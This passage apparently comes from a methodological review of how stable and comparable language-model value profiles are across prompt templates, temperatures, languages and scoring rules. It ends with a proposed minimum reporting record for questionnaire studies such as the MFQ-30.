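The measurement closest to a value questionnaire comes from Nguyen and Ahmad (2026), in *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment*. They gave 12 models, including GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini and Llama 3.1 8B, ten questions from international surveys of human values, on subjects such as trust, religion and abortion. Each model answered under 30 system prompts, which combined a neutral, friendly or combative tone with ten descriptions of the respondent. They also repeated one prompt ten times to measure the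 noise between runs. For each model and question, they added the standard deviation between runs to the standard deviation between prompts, then divided the sum by the standard deviation between the models' average answers. A ratio above 1 means that asking the question once can't reliably distinguish the model from the group average.

The ratio exceeded 1 in 49 of the 117 usable model-question pairs. GPT-4o's ratio exceeded 1 on six of ten questions, with a median of 1.14, and GPT-4o mini's on two, with a median of 0.00. Llama 3.1 8B refused the questions about homosexuality and abortion under all 30 prompts, so averaging cannot fill those gaps in its profile.

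These ratios probably overstate the noise. As the researchers acknowledge, adding two standard deviations gives a larger total than adding the variances and taking the square root. GPT-4o also answered each of the 30 prompts only once, at its default temperature, so the spread between prompts already includes some noise between runs, which the ratio then counts again. *Brittlebench* (2026), a study of prompt sensitivity, notes that the share its own results assign to prompts is an upper limit when each prompt is run only once. An average over all 30 prompts would also be much steadier than a single answer.

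Nguyen and Ahmad's averages reproduced an earlier result. On a two-dimensional map of cultural values, they placed GPT-4o about 0.45 units from the position that Tao and colleagues published for GPT models in 2024. Changing the tone moved Mistral 7B by 2.4 units, the largest shift in the study, but moved Qwen2.5-3B by at most 0.11.

In *Clash of Languages*, Amayuelas, Siatras and colleagues (2026) tested political writing instead of questionnaire answers. They had 11 models write supportive, critical and neutral passages on 14 topics in 16 languages. For each combination of model, language and topic, they trained a classifier to separate that model's supportive passages from its critical ones, then used it to score ten neutral passages on the same axis. Differences among neutral passages from the same model, language and topic made up 88.0 percent of the variance in these scores. Effects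 involving language accounted for 62 percent of the remaining variance, and effects involving the choice of model accounted for 12 percent of it, or about 1.4 percent of the total.

To test how much of the variation within a cell was random sampling, five of the models wrote their neutral passages again at temperature 0. The share of variation within cells was 86.8 percent, compared with 87.3 percent at temperature 0.7. It hardly changed because the ten passages came from ten different prompts, and lowering the temperature does not remove differences between prompts.

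But the 87 percent doesn't measure how much a questionnaire's template matters, because the prompts asked for different genres and subtopics, such as a news article about mitigating climate change or a summary of economic arguments. Some of the variation therefore reflects different questions. Some also comes from the classifier, whose scores for single passages correlated at only 0.34 with human ratings. The temperature test doesn't show that sampling noise is negligible, because a model at temperature 0 still produces only one of the many passages it could have written. Generating several passages from each prompt would have separated these sources.

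When Amayuelas and colleagues split the ten passages into two sets of five, the scores of single cells correlated at 0.398 between the sets, and scores averaged over the 11 models correlated at 0.870. With all ten passages, the Spearman-Brown formula gives reliabilities of about 0.57 and 0.93. A study can therefore measure a pattern shared by many models reliably even when its profiles of individual models are unreliable.

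Messing measured how much different sources contributed to the variance in scores on tasks that did not use a value questionnaire. When language models graded 141 replies to safety tests, the choice of grading model contributed 43.8 percent of the variance in the average score, and the wording of the prompt contributed less than 0.5 percent. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, differences between questions within a subject contributed 72.2 percent and prompts contributed 2.7 percent. The 2.7 percent is for an average over four prompts. With only one prompt, the share would be roughly 10 percent if nothing else changed.

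The MMLU result also depends on which prompts count as acceptable. Messing left out a fifth prompt that lacked the instruction to answer with a letter, because many of its replies were cut off before reaching an answer. Including it and scoring those replies as wrong would have raised the prompts' share to 70 percent. The same decision arises in a value study whenever a template produces refusals or answers that the software can't parse.

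In the safety data and a test on political ideology, standard errors that left out variation across judges and prompts were 53 to 70 percent too small. More data can make the problem worse, because the intervals narrow around the result for the judge and prompt used. In a simulation with votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare two models' replies, 95 percent intervals based on one judge and one prompt contained the target value only 78 percent of the time once the sample reached 2,000 comparisons. A value profile based on 200 runs of one template has the same weakness.

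Even within one experiment, the shares depend on what researchers score. Haase and Gonnermann-Müller (2026), in *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks*, report these percentages of variance:

| Source | Originality of ideas | Number of ideas |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt | 36.4 | 4.2 |
| Choice of model | 40.9 | 51.3 |
| Repeated runs of one model | 10.6 | 33.7 |

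The effect of temperature is just as inconsistent. It made almost no difference to the cultural choices that Didenko and colleagues studied. But *Moral Competence Before Moral Content* (2026) repeated an insider-trading scenario with seven models at temperatures from 0 to 1, and one model's result varied by up to 48 percentage points across temperatures. Results varied by 3 to 10 points across six repeats at a fixed temperature, each with 300 samples.

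### GYROval: shifting levels, similar rankings

GYROval, a benchmark by Didenko and colleagues, has 224 distinct scenarios covering every combination of seven themes, four decision roles and eight narrower values. Each scenario offers two defensible actions. A model's score on one axis is the share of its choices that are secular, and its score on the other is the share that are emancipative (favouring autonomy, equality and a say in decisions). Twenty models answered in English, and eleven of them also answered in Russian and at a second temperature.

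Score levels varied widely with the model's role and the theme. Averaged over all models, the secular or emancipative share was 0.797 when the model judged someone else's behaviour and 0.573 when it acted as an agent, a gap of 22 percent of the scale. Across themes, it ranged from 0.756 for family to 0.549 for science. Some models were far more sensitive to the role than others. On the emancipative axis, DeepSeek V3.2's score varied by 0.071 across the four roles, while GigaChat 2 Max's varied by 0.461.

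Under every condition, the rankings of the models agreed more than expected by chance. The value of Kendall's W expected by chance is higher when there are fewer rankings, so the table also gives the average correlation between pairs of rankings.

| Condition varied | Rankings compared | W expected by chance | W, emancipative | W, secular | Average ρ, emancipative | Average ρ, secular |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
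| Role | 4 | 0.25 | 0.740 | 0.510 | 0.65 | 0.35 |
| Theme | 7 | 0.14 | 0.651 | 0.497 | 0.59 | 0.41 |
| Language | 2 | 0.50 | 0.951 | 0.895 | 0.90 | 0.79 |
| Temperature | 2 | 0.50 | 0.983 | 0.994 | 0.97 | 0.99 |

An average correlation of 0.35 only weakly supports the claim that rankings hold across roles. The correlation is low partly because each role has its own scenarios, so even perfectly stable models would reach only about 0.56 on that axis. Most of the movement was in the middle of the ranking. Claude Sonnet 4.5 came first or second in all four roles on both axes, while T-Lite moved between 4th and 19th place on the emancipative axis.

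Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, drew nearly the opposite conclusion from similar numbers. In a side analysis of emotions and personality traits in nine models' writing, they found an average W of 0.66 across five writing contexts and concluded that model rankings depend on context. They compared W with perfect stability, whereas Didenko and colleagues compared theirs with chance. The nine models' scores were also typically only 0.3 percentage points apart, so tiny changes could reorder them. By comparison, GYROval scores ranged from 0.551 to 0.839.

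In their main experiment, Trhlik and colleagues had five models choose between outcomes while writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video script, or with no such task. The broad order of the outcomes stayed the same, but the rates at which a model traded one outcome for another, such as lives in one region for lives in another, changed by a median factor of 2.47.

GYROval's rankings may look stable partly because the order of the two options never changed. In 129 of the 141 scenarios that a wording check could classify, the secular or emancipative action came second. A model that tends to pick the second option would therefore score high in every role, theme and language, which would make its rank look stable. A pilot found no substantial effect of option order, but no record remains of which models or how many scenarios it covered.

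GYROval also has no human baseline, so its scores can't show whether a model is more secular than people are. It uses a single template, so it can't show how much model rankings depend on the template, which is the most important question for comparing papers. Didenko and colleagues cite work by Mizrahi and colleagues in which W between model rankings under different templates fell below 0.55 on 10 of 25 benchmark tasks. Didenko and colleagues also did not estimate variance components, although their crossed design would allow it.

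### What carries over to the MFQ and PVQ

The formula applies to any questionnaire, but the percentages do not. GYROval's roles and themes change what a question is about, while a template should change only how it is asked. A tendency to favour high numbers can also affect answers to the MFQ and PVQ, but not a choice between two actions. Nguyen and Ahmad used survey questions closer in format to the MFQ and PVQ, but analysed each question separately. An MFQ-30 score averages six items, which reduces prompt effects by a factor of about 2.4 if they vary independently between items, but does not reduce a shift that is the same for all six.

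There is little direct evidence on how prompt wording affects scores on the two questionnaires. In *Knowing But Not Doing* (2026), the standard deviation of PVQ scores across five versions of the prompt was 9.3 percent of their average, compared with 1.7 to 2.5 percent for tasks in which models made decisions or selected values. For a value with an average rating of 4, 9.3 percent is about 0.37 points, somewhat more than the 0.3 assumed for templates in the invented example. When Andersen and Dichas reworded the cue before the answer in the MFQ-30, the average scores shifted but the order of the foundations barely changed (W = 0.963). That result comes from a single model with 1.5 billion parameters.

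These results match GYROval in finding levels less stable than orders. They cover small changes of wording but not the reversed scales and relabelled options that had the largest effects in other experiments.

A large variance component for the model could reflect response habits rather than different values. Didenko and colleagues, citing Meyer and colleagues, report that response habits account for 81 to 90 percent of the variance in models' answers to personality and risk questionnaires, compared with 9 to 16 percent in people's answers. Any of these analyses would count a habit that is stable within each model as a difference between models.

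### An experiment that could settle it

To measure the components for the MFQ-30, researchers would need to test every template on every model at every temperature, repeatedly. They could start with two dated snapshots of GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, GPT-4.1, two sizes of Llama 3.1 and both Llama 4 models. They would use ten templates, including those from the published papers, with the rating scale in both directions and at three temperatures, and repeat each item five times in every combination. With 30 items and eight models, that makes 72,000 requests in total, 2.4 times as many as Costa and colleagues sent to each model in their persona study.

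A variance estimated from only a handful of prompt templates is nearly useless. In Kishore's simulation, four templates gave a variance component of 0.053, with a 95 percent interval from 0.016 to 0.996. Kishore recommends using six to ten templates and having two experts confirm beforehand that the templates all mean the same thing.

The researchers would also have to check that the temperature setting works. In *The One-Word Census* (2026), 47 of 105 model services reached through the intermediary OpenRouter ignored a request for temperature 0. Repeating part of the experiment a month later would help detect unannounced model updates. Comparing scoring rules would need no extra requests, because the researchers can apply each paper's rule to the same saved replies.

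A smaller version of the experiment could resolve the conflict over GPT-4o mini. It would test the July 2024 snapshot on both the MFQ-30 and the MFQ-2, using Aksoy's template and Costa and colleagues' template with each questionnaire. If purity ranks above loyalty on the MFQ-30 and below it on the MFQ-2 with both templates, the questionnaire items explain the conflict. If the order changes with the template instead, the template explains it. If neither original combination reproduces its published order, the most likely causes are a change in the model or an unreported setting.

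Both experiments would have to finish testing the GPT models before their shutdown on 14 January 2027, and neither can include GPT-3, GPT-3.5 or the original GPT-4, which are no longer available. Other fields have the same problem. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (2026) re-tested a study of how similar models' writing is, and two of the 15 models returned "model not found" when the researchers tried a second wording.

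Statistical software can handle scattered missing answers, but not a model that has no data for any of the new conditions. Using a newer model's components instead would be a guess, since the median noise ratio on the same questions was 1.14 for GPT-4o and 0.00 for GPT-4o mini.

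## What a study must report for its profile to be comparable

To compare two value profiles, readers need to know how each team obtained its scores and how much those scores depend on the method. The most widely backed checklist requires authors to report the model, prompt and settings, so that another team can repeat the procedure. It does not require them to test a second prompt template. If a paper satisfies every item but its profile conflicts with another paper's, readers may still be unable to tell whether the difference comes from the model or the prompt.

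### What existing proposals require

The checklist is *GUIDE-LLM*, which Feuerriegel, Barrie and colleagues (2026) introduced in *A reporting checklist for large language models in behavioural science*. Sixty-eight experts rated 29 candidate items, and 80 experts then voted on a revised list. Fourteen items passed the two-thirds threshold. Authors must report the exact model version, the date and route of access, the settings, the number of runs, the prompts and any filtering of replies, and state whether they share their code. Eight further items are optional, including comparisons with other models or methods and the risk that the test was in the model's training data. Both of these matter a great deal for a public questionnaire like the MFQ-30.

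Lin (2026), in *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology*, bases the requirements on what a study claims. Researchers who use a model to label texts mainly have to show that the labels are accurate. Researchers who attribute a psychological trait to a model must also show that its scores agree across repeated runs and differently worded prompts, that answers to items on the same trait correlate, and that the scores relate to other measures as expected.

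*R.U.Psycho* (Schelb, Garcia and colleagues, 2025) offers software rather than a standard. A single configuration file lists the models, prompt template, personas and questionnaire. The software sends the requests, filters out refusals and matches each remaining reply to an answer option. Another team can rerun the file, but the file stores only what the researchers requested, not what the provider did with the request. Schelb and colleagues refer readers to Löhn and colleagues (2024) for a review of how little such research is standardised.

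| Proposal | Model version | More than one template | Repeated runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feuerriegel and colleagues | Required, with date | Optional | Authors report the number |
| Lin | Required, with date | Required for claims about a model's traits | Required for the same claims |
| Schelb and colleagues | Stored in the file | Possible | Built in |
| Chetvergov and colleagues | Fixed model files | Both option orders for choices | One run at temperature 0 |

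Even a precise-looking model name can be wrong. The checklist gives "GPT-4o-mini-2024-12-17" as an example of good practice, but OpenAI's retirement pages list only one standard text snapshot of GPT-4o mini, dated 18 July 2024. Copying the model name from the API response avoids this kind of error.

### Where the proposals conflict

Researchers disagree mainly over whether a replication should produce identical output. Barrie, Palmer and Spirling (2024) reran the same labelling tasks over several months. They found more variation between runs in commercial models than in crowd workers, but less in a Llama model they ran on their own computers. They recommend models with downloadable weights because these come closest to allowing exact replication.

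Timoneda and Vallejo Vera (2026), in *Replicability, Reproducibility, and Robustness in Political and Social Science Research*, accept most of that diagnosis but object to the comparison with people because it sets several models against a single pool of workers. They also propose a different test of a successful replication, which is whether it recovers the same distribution of results. Under this test, a team would publish the average and spread of its loyalty scores over many runs, and a second team would check whether its own scores fit that distribution.

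Their test suits value profiles better, because temperature 0 can hide a model's uncertainty without guaranteeing identical replies. Lin likewise requires repeated runs at temperature 0, and Schelb and colleagues sample at temperature 1. But a distribution from one template can be very narrow and still be centred on the wrong value.

Lin's rule for choosing the number of runs has the same limitation. Researchers keep sampling until the 95 percent interval around the average is narrow enough, such as ±0.2 on a five-point scale. With standard deviation s between runs, this takes about (1.96 × s / 0.2)² runs, or 24 if s is 0.5. But the spread that Costa and colleagues measured for GPT-4o implies a standard deviation of only about 0.04 for a foundation score. Under the rule, researchers could stop almost immediately, before they had learned anything about the template's effect.

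A second conflict concerns the wording of questionnaire items. Lin advises against reusing items from human tests word for word, since a model may have memorised them, but rewording the MFQ-30 makes the scores harder to compare with published profiles and human averages. Researchers can run both versions and report the scores separately. A large gap between the two would suggest that the familiar wording affects the answers, although the new wording could also have changed an item's meaning.

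### Combining scores from different answer formats

Some studies average questionnaire ratings, choices and free text into one profile. Chetvergov and colleagues consider this justified only if researchers first show that each format gives reliable results, that enough replies are usable, and that the results carry over between formats on the same items.

Their check for free text compares two sets of ten value scores for each situation, one derived from the replies the model rated highly and the other from the answer it wrote itself. They measure the similarity of the two sets, then subtract the average similarity between ratings for one situation and answers to another, chosen at random. Without the subtraction, a model that favoured benevolence everywhere would seem consistent even if its answers had no connection with its ratings of the same situation. If the similarity is 0.60 for matching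 situations and 0.55 for random pairs, only the difference of 0.05 counts.

The difference was positive in all 18 configurations where it could be calculated, with a median of 0.07. The study still does not conclude that any model has the same value profile in both formats. It requires at least 80 percent usable data in each of the four collections of situations, and no configuration reached that level because the scoring software found no values in too many of the free answers. The study therefore treats the relationship as unmeasured, which is more accurate than counting missing values as zeros.

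The 80 percent cut-off for valid replies is a convention. Oh and Demberg's repeat of Takemoto's procedure on Llama 2 7B would narrowly miss it, with 79.77 percent valid. Whether the missing replies differ from the others matters more than that small shortfall. Chetvergov and colleagues also took only one reply per prompt, at temperature 0, so their reliability checks cover option order and different collections of situations but not repeated sampling.

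PVQ items have no counterparts among the situations that Chetvergov and colleagues used, and MFQ-30 items have none among the vignettes, so nobody can check item by item whether results carry over from one kind of test to the other. Under the rule, a paper that uses both kinds should publish a separate profile for each.

### A minimum record

The table sets out the least a paper needs to report, with an invented MFQ-30 study of GPT-4o mini as the example.

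| Entry | Invented example | Error it prevents |
|---|---|---|
| Snapshot and access route | gpt-4o-mini-2024-07-18, called directly through OpenAI's API | Treating two systems with one name as the same model |
| Dates | 2 and 3 November 2026; 96 requests repeated on 1 December | Overlooking a silent update |
| Full template | Eight wordings, printed in full; one item per request; no system prompt | Attributing the effect of the prompt to the model |
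| Option orders | Each wording used with the lowest rating first and with the highest first | Counting a preference for a position as a value |
| Temperature | 1, with other sampling settings at their defaults | Comparing averages that the settings have pushed apart |
| Runs | Three per item, wording and order, or 1,536 requests; reply caching off | Mistaking noise for a difference, or a stored reply for stability |
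| Scoring rule | Average of all usable ratings for the foundation, 0 to 5; raw and centred scores | Mistaking a difference in arithmetic for a conflict |
| Exclusions | 22 unusable replies, 18 of them to purity items; no retries; no wordings dropped | Hiding a shift caused by selective refusals |
| Item-level data | One row per request, with the raw reply and the time | Being unable to rescore the answers later |
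| Uncertainty across templates | Loyalty 3.00 ± 0.27 | Presenting one wording's result as the model's score |

The template entry has to cover how the items were presented during the session as well as their wording. Marks and Vollberg (2026), in *The psychophysics of affect in large language models*, asked GPT-5 nano and Kimi K2.5 how good or bad it would feel to win or lose various sums. In the curves they fitted to the answers, doubling a sum raised the strength of the rating by about 12 to 15 percent when each sum came in a separate request, and by 83 to 97 percent when all the sums came in one request. Showing a model its earlier ratings gave results in between. A model could adjust its ratings to one another in the same way when given a list of MFQ items, although this study did not use value questionnaires.

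Feuerriegel and colleagues note that some models, including GPT-5, no longer let users set the temperature. A study of such a model should report temperature as "not settable" and include any setting for how long the model reasons.

The entry for runs should show that no replies came from a cache. Lin warns that some research software and intermediary services store a reply and return it when they receive the same request again. Ten copies of one stored reply would look like perfect test–retest reliability. If caching can't be turned off, Lin suggests adding a unique identifier to each prompt. Turning caching off is better because the identifier slightly changes the template.

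A study needs to report how many replies it excluded for each foundation. In the invented study, only 1.4 percent of all replies are unusable, but 18 of the 288 purity replies are, or 6.3 percent. If the usable purity ratings average 3.10, replacing the missing ones with 0 gives 2.91 and replacing them with 5 gives 3.22. These limits show how much the exclusions could change the average, whatever the model would have answered.

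Marks and Vollberg follow this practice for the base version of Llama 3.1 405B. They list 269 questionable ratings by reason, including 191 in which the model merely repeated the amount of money, and show the results with and without those ratings. The exclusions made little difference, changing the predicted rating for winning £5 from +41 to +43 and for losing £5 from −32 to −33.

The entry should also list any templates the researchers tried and abandoned. If a team tests ten wordings and publishes the one with the fewest refusals or the most striking profile, readers can't detect that selection from the final prompt.

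Item-level data let others apply a different scoring rule or estimate uncertainty properly. Fan and colleagues kept only totals for each test and template. With these totals, they could show that the average change between model releases rises from 8.0 to 8.9 points if unreadable answers count as wrong, but they could not compare releases question by question, which would have estimated the uncertainty better.

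This example shows how to calculate the last entry. Suppose the eight wordings, each averaged over both option orders, give loyalty scores of 2.6, 2.7, 2.8, 2.9, 3.0, 3.1, 3.4 and 3.5. Their mean is 3.00 and their standard deviation is 0.32. The standard error is 0.32/√8 = 0.11, and multiplying it by 2.36, the t value for eight observations, gives a 95 percent interval of ±0.27. A paper that used only one of these wordings could have reported a score as low as 2.6 or as high as 3.5.

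If a second team used eight wordings of its own and got 3.30 with the same spread, the difference of 0.30 would have a 95 percent interval of about ±0.34, so it would not be good evidence of a conflict. The calculation treats the wordings as independent samples of reasonable ways to ask the question, so near-copies of one prompt would make the interval too narrow. A study should report the effect of option order separately, because it shifts scores in a consistent direction. In this example, loyalty might average 2.85 with the lowest rating first and 3.15 with the highest first.

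### Three published papers

Three of the moral-foundation studies fall short of this record in different ways, and none reports an estimate of uncertainty across templates. Between runs, Abdulhai et al. changed the label in the worked example, while Nunes et al. and Oliver et al. changed the order of the material.

The main problem with Abdulhai and colleagues' paper is the scoring rule. The paper describes two, and only the saved answers could show which one produced a given point on the plot.

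Nunes and colleagues identify their GPT-4 snapshot exactly and report invalid conversations in unusual detail, though a separate count for each reason a conversation was invalid would have prevented the mismatch between their text and their table. More seriously, they omit the average score for each foundation. The paper didn't need those averages to answer its own question, but other researchers can't compare the profile with their own without them.

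Oliver and colleagues report a temperature of 0 on public chat websites, but it is doubtful that they could set it. If they could, the paper should say how. Otherwise, it should list the temperature as "not settable", and the results can't count as a test at temperature 0. The model identifier doesn't help, because it doesn't show which settings the website used. For studies that have to use a website, Lin recommends recording the model selected, the times of each session and any active memory or custom instructions, and stating that the exact version and settings are unknown.

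### Objections

Providers can change a model without notice, whatever a study reports, and Feuerriegel and colleagues accept that reporting the settings does not guarantee reproducibility. A good record can still narrow down why scores changed. Researchers can run a downloaded model alongside the commercial one and repeat part of the study a month later with the same software. If only the commercial model's scores change, the analysis code is probably not the cause, and the raw replies will show whether the model's ratings changed or it refused more often. This comparison detects large changes but can't reveal what the provider did. Using only downloadable models would avoid the problem, but the values of the most widely used commercial models would go unstudied.

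Cost is a weak objection for a questionnaire, because the example's 1,536 requests are about a twentieth of what Costa and colleagues sent to each model in their persona study. Spreading existing runs over several templates also requires no extra requests. Most of the added work is writing the wordings and checking that they mean the same thing. A team would need about 13 wordings to bring the interval in the example down to ±0.2.

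The objection is stronger for large scenario studies. Chetvergov and colleagues sent 27,944 requests to each configuration, and using eight versions of every prompt would have raised that to more than 220,000. Such a study could use one template for every situation and test the other seven on a random sample of situations. This would give a rough estimate of the uncertainty across templates.

Feuerriegel and colleagues argue that a short list of reminders is useful because papers often omit even the exact model version or prompt, although some of the experts they consulted worried that checklists encourage box-ticking. The errors in the three papers above support their argument, since a single accurate line would have prevented most of the confusion.

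A more fundamental objection is that a standard template would make studies agree without making their results valid. Timoneda and Vallejo Vera propose a standard prompt script for tasks such as labelling political texts, where researchers can check the results against expert labels. A value questionnaire has no correct answers to check against, so a bias in the shared template would go unnoticed.

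A shared template is useful if each team also runs several wordings of its own. If two teams get similar profiles with the shared template but not with their own wordings, the wording is probably why. If their profiles differ even with the shared template, they should look for differences in the model snapshot, the settings or the scoring.

That comparison can explain a conflict, but it can't show that the scores measure values. *Position: Stop evaluating AI with human tests* (2026) argues that psychologists calibrate their tests to particular human populations, so using them on models without validation risks misrepresenting what they measure. Lin's condition for comparing a model's average with a human one is measurement invariance, which means that the same underlying level of a trait leads to the same pattern of answers in both groups. If models favour high numbers more than people do,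 a model's loyalty score can exceed the human average even though it gives loyalty no more weight. A study that hasn't tested for measurement invariance can report a reproducible profile, but it has no sound basis for calling the model more loyal or more liberal than people.
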